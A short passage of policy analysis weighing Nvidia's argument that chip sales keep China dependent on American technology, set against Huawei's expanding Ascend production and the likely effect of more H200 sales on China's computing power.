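Nvidia's other argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which suggests that many developers would stay with Nvidia if they could. But Huawei expanded production of its Ascend 910B and 910C while Nvidia was selling China 1.5 million H20s. As long as Huawei can sell all the chips it makes, more H200 sales would probably add to China's computing power without replacing many of Huawei's chips.
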